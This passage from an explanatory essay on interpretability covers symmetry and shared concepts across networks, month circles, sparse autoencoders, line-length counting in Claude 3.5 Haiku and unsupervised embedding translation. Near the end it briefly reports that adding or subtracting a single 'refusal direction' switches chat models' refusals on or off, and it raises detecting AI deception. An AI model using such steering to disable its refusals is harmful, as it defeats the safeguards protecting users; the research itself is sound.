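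The agents' concepts differ because many divisions of the grid are almost equally good. For example, a starting square on a diagonal could belong to the triangle on either side. To extract a common concept, Möller and Polani searched for a division of the grid that shared as much information as possible with every agent's memory, while slightly penalising the information it contained about the grid. From eight agents with four memory states each, they obtained a common concept with nine symbols. One symbol stood for the centre of the world, which no single agent had represented. The common concepts were also usually much more symmetric than the individual agents' concepts.

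Möller and Polani then fitted an agent to the common concept without retraining the agent, by swapping the meanings of its four sensor signals and four actions. There are only $24 \times 24 = 576$ ways to do this, compared with about $10^{19}$ possible control programs for an agent with four memory states. The best swaps brought the agent's concept much closer to the common one.

Here the requirement to agree made the concepts more symmetric, whereas the usual argument is that symmetry leads to shared concepts. The symmetry was already in the environment, since turning or reflecting the grid leaves the scent pattern unchanged. Each agent's arbitrary choices hid part of that symmetry, and combining the agents recovered it. The researchers computed the common concept themselves, so the simulation doesn't show that agents would reach it by communicating.

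If human communication has a similar effect, text may be more symmetric than the concepts of the people who write it. Language models trained on that text would then share symmetric concepts partly because people had to understand one another. This is speculation, but it would make a symmetry of the world harder to distinguish from a regularity of human data.

### Tests that would separate the causes

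The most direct test is to remove a symmetry from the data and train new networks. If they still share the same structure, its cause must lie in their architecture or training. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test by changing the notation from base ten to base fifteen. The remainders that their models represented also changed, so neither the architecture nor the training had fixed them. It can be hard to remove a symmetry completely, though. When the direct links between months were erased, the months still formed a circle because words like "ski" indicated the season.

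Comparing networks trained on data from different sensors helps separate the effects of the world from the effects of one way of recording it. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes using astronomy for this comparison because different instruments observe the same galaxies. Astronomers have already combined these observations into a single physical account, which provides an independent standard for checking whether models agree on the physics. Agreement across instruments could still come from the training process, because SGD can cancel out an invertible change to the inputs.

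But Ziyin and Chuang's theory also predicts that changing the *labels* will break the match. Suppose network B receives the same inputs as network A, but the first label and its noise are ten times as large. SGD then makes $a$ ten times as large as $b$, and the CKA between the networks falls from 1 to 0.71. Ziyin and Chuang note that experiments have not yet confirmed this prediction. If networks still agreed after such a change, their agreement would need another explanation.

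To measure the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train every architecture on every data set with the same optimizer, then repeat this with other optimizers. Comparing published models can't replace these experiments, because the models' developers chose architecture, data and training method together.

Training on non-human data tests whether agreement depends on human culture. Edamadaka and colleagues came close to this by studying models of molecules, materials and proteins, whose structures don't depend on how people describe everyday objects. But people still chose which substances to include and what the models should predict. People also shape larger collections that add satellite images and medical scans, because they design the instruments and decide where to point them. Most of these data also describe the world at scales that people find useful, and a learner trained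 on another scale might need different concepts. That difference would not refute natural abstractions if learners at the same scale still agreed.

Researchers could run all these tests together in a simulated world, where they could remove a symmetry from the world itself and let agents with different sensors and goals gather their own data. The best evidence that symmetry causes the agreement would be if agents with different architectures and optimizers agreed in the symmetric world and stopped agreeing once the symmetry was removed.

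## Reading a network when a symmetry is known

A language model's activity at one word is a list of thousands of numbers. The concept of a month could be in one of those numbers, in a direction (a weighted sum of many of them), or in something larger. The calendar's symmetry narrows this down. Each of its irreps needs a plane, except for the constant and alternating waves, so the search is for a subspace that carries an irrep. A single neuron's role in that subspace is partly arbitrary, because the same circle can lie at any angle in its plane.

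### A procedure for the months

1. Name the group. Here it is the twelve shifts of the calendar, and counts of how often pairs of months occur together can check that the text respects them.
2. Predict the waves. The group allows a constant wave, an alternating wave, and five planes with one to five cycles a year. The counts also predict their sizes.
3. Find the planes. Average the activity at each month's name over many sentences, which gives twelve lists of numbers, $h_0$ to $h_{11}$. For $k$ cycles a year, two directions span the plane:

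$$
C_k = \sum_{m=0}^{11} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{12}\right) h_m, \qquad S_k = \sum_{m=0}^{11} \sin\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{12}\right) h_m.
$$

4. Shift the activity by one month. Turn the part in plane $k$ by $30k$ degrees and reverse the sign of the alternating part. Turning only the first plane would leave the others at the old month.
5. Check the output. If the model used to continue "Two months from August is" with October, it should now give November.

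The third step can't fail, since any twelve lists of numbers can be written as a sum of such waves. If the symmetry holds, $C_k$ and $S_k$ also have the same length and are perpendicular. Twelve random directions in a large network would nearly pass this check too, because they are almost perpendicular to one another, but all their waves would have about the same size. So the sizes have to match the prediction as well. Even then, only the last two steps test whether the model uses the planes. Engels and colleagues carried out a version of those steps when they moved the point for a day around its circle and the model's answer changed accordingly.

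### Which group, and where

The symmetry group of the 12-month calendar is the right one to use at the word "August", but not everywhere in the model. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model adds using base-ten waves, which a search for waves of period 12 would miss.

There too, the planes are easier to understand than the neurons. Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 addition neurons fall into clusters, one for each period, and that each cluster writes to its own plane. For "four hours after 18:00", every neuron in the period-5 cluster contributes an arrow of some length, and the arrows add up to one that points to the position of 22, though no single arrow gives the answer. The period-2 cluster has two neurons, one for certain odd sums and one for certain even sums. Silencing both shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

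A more demanding test of such a description is whether it can improve the model. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B about dates up to 95 months ahead. They then trained a small addition to its weights in two ways, each time using only questions whose sum was at most 24. One version learned from the correct answers. The other never received an answer: its training only pushed the activity in eight planes of layer 18 towards evenly spaced rings. (The two "planes" with period 2 are really lines.)

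| Version of the model | Month questions right |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 36.3% |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% |
| Trained only on the rings | 73.3% |
| Original, with the improved planes copied in | 37.3% |

The third row is good evidence that the planes matter, but the fourth makes it harder to say how. Copying the rings into the original model did not work, as it should have if they contained everything the model had been missing. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must also have changed something outside the planes. Training on answers also did not teach the model the calendar's symmetry. Its gains were largest for sums up to 36, even though adding another twelve months never changes the answer.

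### Cutting a circle into pieces

For most of a network, researchers don't know in advance which concepts to look for. To find them, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. They call these directions features and try to work out what each one represents. Sparse autoencoders suit concepts that each correspond to a single direction.

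The tool handles circles awkwardly. The coefficients in the sum can't be negative, so two directions reach only the wedge between them. Three directions, 120 degrees apart, can reach the whole plane with at most two active at a time. Twelve directions, one for each month, need only one active at a time, which suits a tool designed to keep few features active. The researcher then gets twelve separate features, with no indication in the list that they form a cycle.

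Symmetry also makes the choice of directions arbitrary. On a continuous circle, we can turn the three arrows by any angle and get an equally good dictionary. Two runs of the tool on the same network could therefore return different but equally correct features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this is one reason learned dictionaries vary from run to run. They also argue that changing a single feature often steers a model badly because it pushes the activity off the curve instead of along it.

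They distinguish three outcomes:

- In **capture**, a small fixed group of features reconstructs the whole shape, using no more features than the shape has dimensions.
- In **shattering**, different features cover different stretches of it.
- In **dilution**, many overlapping features share the work, and no small group is enough.

In an artificial test, Bhalla and colleagues hid 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. The tool captured the shapes best when it could use about four features at a time. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer and became diluted when it could use more.

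They then trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The result was mostly dilution, because reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions. For the years, some features responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The autoencoders had preserved the shape, but someone inspecting one feature at a time wouldn't have seen it.

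One can try to work out which features belong to the same curve. Grouping features that point in similar directions worked poorly, since features at opposite ends of a curve may point in different directions. Grouping worked better when based on which features are active together and which exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the rest. This recovered the curves for temperature and colour, but Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing. Someone who knows the symmetry can also check the groups against it. Features that tile a circle of months, for example, should have the same response curve, each shifted by some number of months.

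### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a curved representation in a large model. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which is common on the internet. The task is difficult because the model receives text as tokens, which don't directly show how many characters they contain.

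Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of ten million features and found ten that track the number of characters since the last line break. One, for example, is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active. When they averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation.

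As with the years, a linear probe could read the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), although the model doesn't store it along a straight line.

The curve, unlike a straight line, lets the model compare the current character count with the width of the line of text. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both leaves the right decision unchanged. This is a joint symmetry, like the interval between two months. Certain attention heads (the parts of a transformer that compare positions in the text) apply matrices that turn one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a width a few characters larger. The directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before this turn, and close to 1 afterwards for the pairs that lined up. A head therefore responds strongly when the end of the line of text is a certain distance away, whatever the width.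 If the counts and widths lay on a straight line, a matrix could only stretch the count, and the product of count and width doesn't show whether the two are close. Several heads with different offsets together give a fine estimate of the characters left.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's main dimensions seriously harmed the model's performance only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count inside the six dimensions changed the model's decision about whether to break the line before "aluminum".

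The symmetry is only approximate. The features cover wider ranges as the count grows, so the model tells 20 from 25 more easily than 120 from 125. The training method that sharpened Llama's rings also helped less with the count. When Todd and colleagues trained Llama on an idealised helix for the count, its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training lowered it to 4.6.

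Gurnee and colleagues say the features impose a "complexity tax" because they break one simple object into many interacting parts. Describing the curve directly reduces this complexity, but it takes researchers a lot of time and is straightforward only when they already know which quantity varies along the curve.

### Translating between two networks

Suppose two networks each hold one copy of the wave with $k$ cycles a year, and a one-month shift turns both planes by the same angle. Let $R$ be the matrix for that turn. A linear map $A$ from one plane to the other respects the shifts if shifting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then shifting, so $AR = RA$. A two-by-two matrix has four free numbers, but for $k$ from 1 to 5 this equation leaves only a scale $r$ and an angle $\varphi$:

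$$
A = r\begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}.
$$

A linear map that respects the shifts must be zero between waves with different numbers of cycles. Across all the calendar's waves, such a map has 12 free numbers, while an arbitrary linear map has $12 \times 12 = 144$. Without noise, knowing one month's representation in both networks is enough to fit all 12. We could then test the map on words not used in the fit, such as "Christmas".

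If each network holds two copies of a wave, the map can mix the copies, so it takes eight numbers to specify instead of two. If the networks hold different waves, as networks trained on group multiplication often do, no linear map that respects the shifts can carry the month from one network to the other, even though both encode it.

### Which one is January?

Without the labels, each network shows only twelve unnamed dots, and there are $12!$, or 479,001,600, ways to pair one network's dots with another's. If similarity depends only on distance and neighbouring months are the most similar, the geometry rules out nearly all of these pairings. The 24 that remain are the twelve rotations of the circle and the same twelve with the order of the months reversed. All 24 fit perfectly, so the geometry doesn't determine which dot is January or which direction around the circle is forward in time.

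Any further information has to come from an asymmetry. "May" is a good candidate because models often place it off the circle. Identifying May in both networks reduces the 24 pairings to two, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps April and June. Identifying a second month shows which is correct, unless that month is November, which lies opposite May and is matched the same way in both pairings.

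Links to other words can also identify a month, but they can mislead. If one network learned from British text and the other from Australian text, aligning them by seasonal words alone would pair January in one with July in the other.

### Translation without a dictionary

Real collections of text are much less regular than a calendar, which may be why translation without any labels can work. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and different models usually produce lists that can't be compared directly. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between such models without a single text known to both. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million embeddings from each model, made from different passages, and trains a translator to meet four requirements:

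- A second network, trained to spot translations, can't tell them from real embeddings.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back returns to where it started.
- An embedding also survives a trip into a shared space and back to its own.
- Texts keep the same similarities to one another after translation.

Jha and colleagues then translated new embeddings and looked for the closest match among 8,192 candidates from the target model:

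| Test | How often the closest match was the right text |
| --- | --- |
| Text models built on different base networks | 82–100% |
| The same pairs without translation | About 0% |
| Medical records, with translators trained on Wikipedia questions and answers | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0–72% |

(The first three rows leave out pairs of models built on the same base network, BERT, whose embeddings mostly matched even without translation.) The translations also kept much of the content. An existing tool recovered text from translated embeddings of company emails, and another language model judged that this text revealed information about up to 80 per cent of the emails.

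Symmetry could make this method fail. If some rotation mapped the target model's cloud of embeddings onto itself, any translator that met the four requirements would still meet them when followed by that rotation, and training could not distinguish the original translator from the rotated one. So the high scores are evidence that no rotation both preserves the cloud and moves texts far from their places.

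Jha and colleagues didn't investigate which irregularities break the symmetry. Plausibly, some topics are far more common than others, the cloud is wider in some directions, and the gaps between topics are uneven. Two of their results fit this explanation. For one pair of models, accuracy rose from 1 per cent to 81 per cent when one side supplied 50,000 embeddings instead of 10,000, as one would expect if the method had to detect subtle differences in density. The method also did worse on medical records, where the mix of topics differs from Wikipedia's. But unfamiliar text could lower accuracy for other reasons, and training was so unstable that Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A direct test would use sentences that differ only in the month they name, with every month equally common. If the explanation is right, the translator should often learn one of the 23 wrong pairings.

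The result covers embedding models trained for similar purposes, mostly on text, and Jha and colleagues limit their general conjecture to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. The result supports the idea that such models share a geometry, but not that symmetry is the reason, because the translation here depends on a lack of symmetry.

### Honesty and harm

People who want to know whether an AI system is deceiving them need to find concepts like honesty and harm in its network, but nobody has identified a symmetry group for either.

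Some changes to a statement, such as rewording it or translating it into French, don't affect its honesty. This implies only that a measure of honesty should stay constant under those changes, not where in the network to find it. The planes for the months came from how a month *changes* under a shift, but a property that stays the same carries only the trivial irrep, so the theory can't distinguish honesty from any other property that rewording preserves. It is also hard to list the rewordings that preserve honesty without first defining honesty.

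Negation looks more promising, because it exchanges true and false statements, and doing it twice changes nothing. This gives a group of two elements whose only nontrivial irrep is a sign, so we would expect a direction along which negation reverses the activity. But activity along a direction that only registered the word "not" would also reverse. Truth also differs from honesty, since an honest person can be wrong.

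The theorems about irreps and the circles of months therefore give no direct reason to expect that different networks encode honesty in the same way, or that people could read the encoding if they did.

Symmetry may not be necessary, however. When Karkada and colleagues erased the direct links between months, the circle survived because the season affects so many other words. Korchinski and colleagues apply similar reasoning to attributes with two values. If attributes such as sex and royalty are only weakly correlated, "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, so the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Such analogies survive even when researchers delete every sentence that contains both words of a pair. Honesty could leave a similar trace in text, since it affects how often people use words like "fraud", "swear" and "admit". The theorems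 about natural latents don't require a group either.

Researchers have found readable structure for concepts with no known symmetry. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that in several chat models a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. Bhalla and colleagues grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and found a structure for political bias and, without looking for it, another for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

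These cases make the looser view credible, but refusal is a behaviour, and a direction that controls it may not match what people mean by harm. A direction learned from text could also track what people *call* honest rather than what is honest. With the months, a researcher can catch such mistakes by first using the symmetry group to predict the angles between the months, then checking them in the network. Honesty has no predicted shape, so a researcher has to rely on examples and on changing the activity to see what the model does, preferably in situations not used to find the direction.
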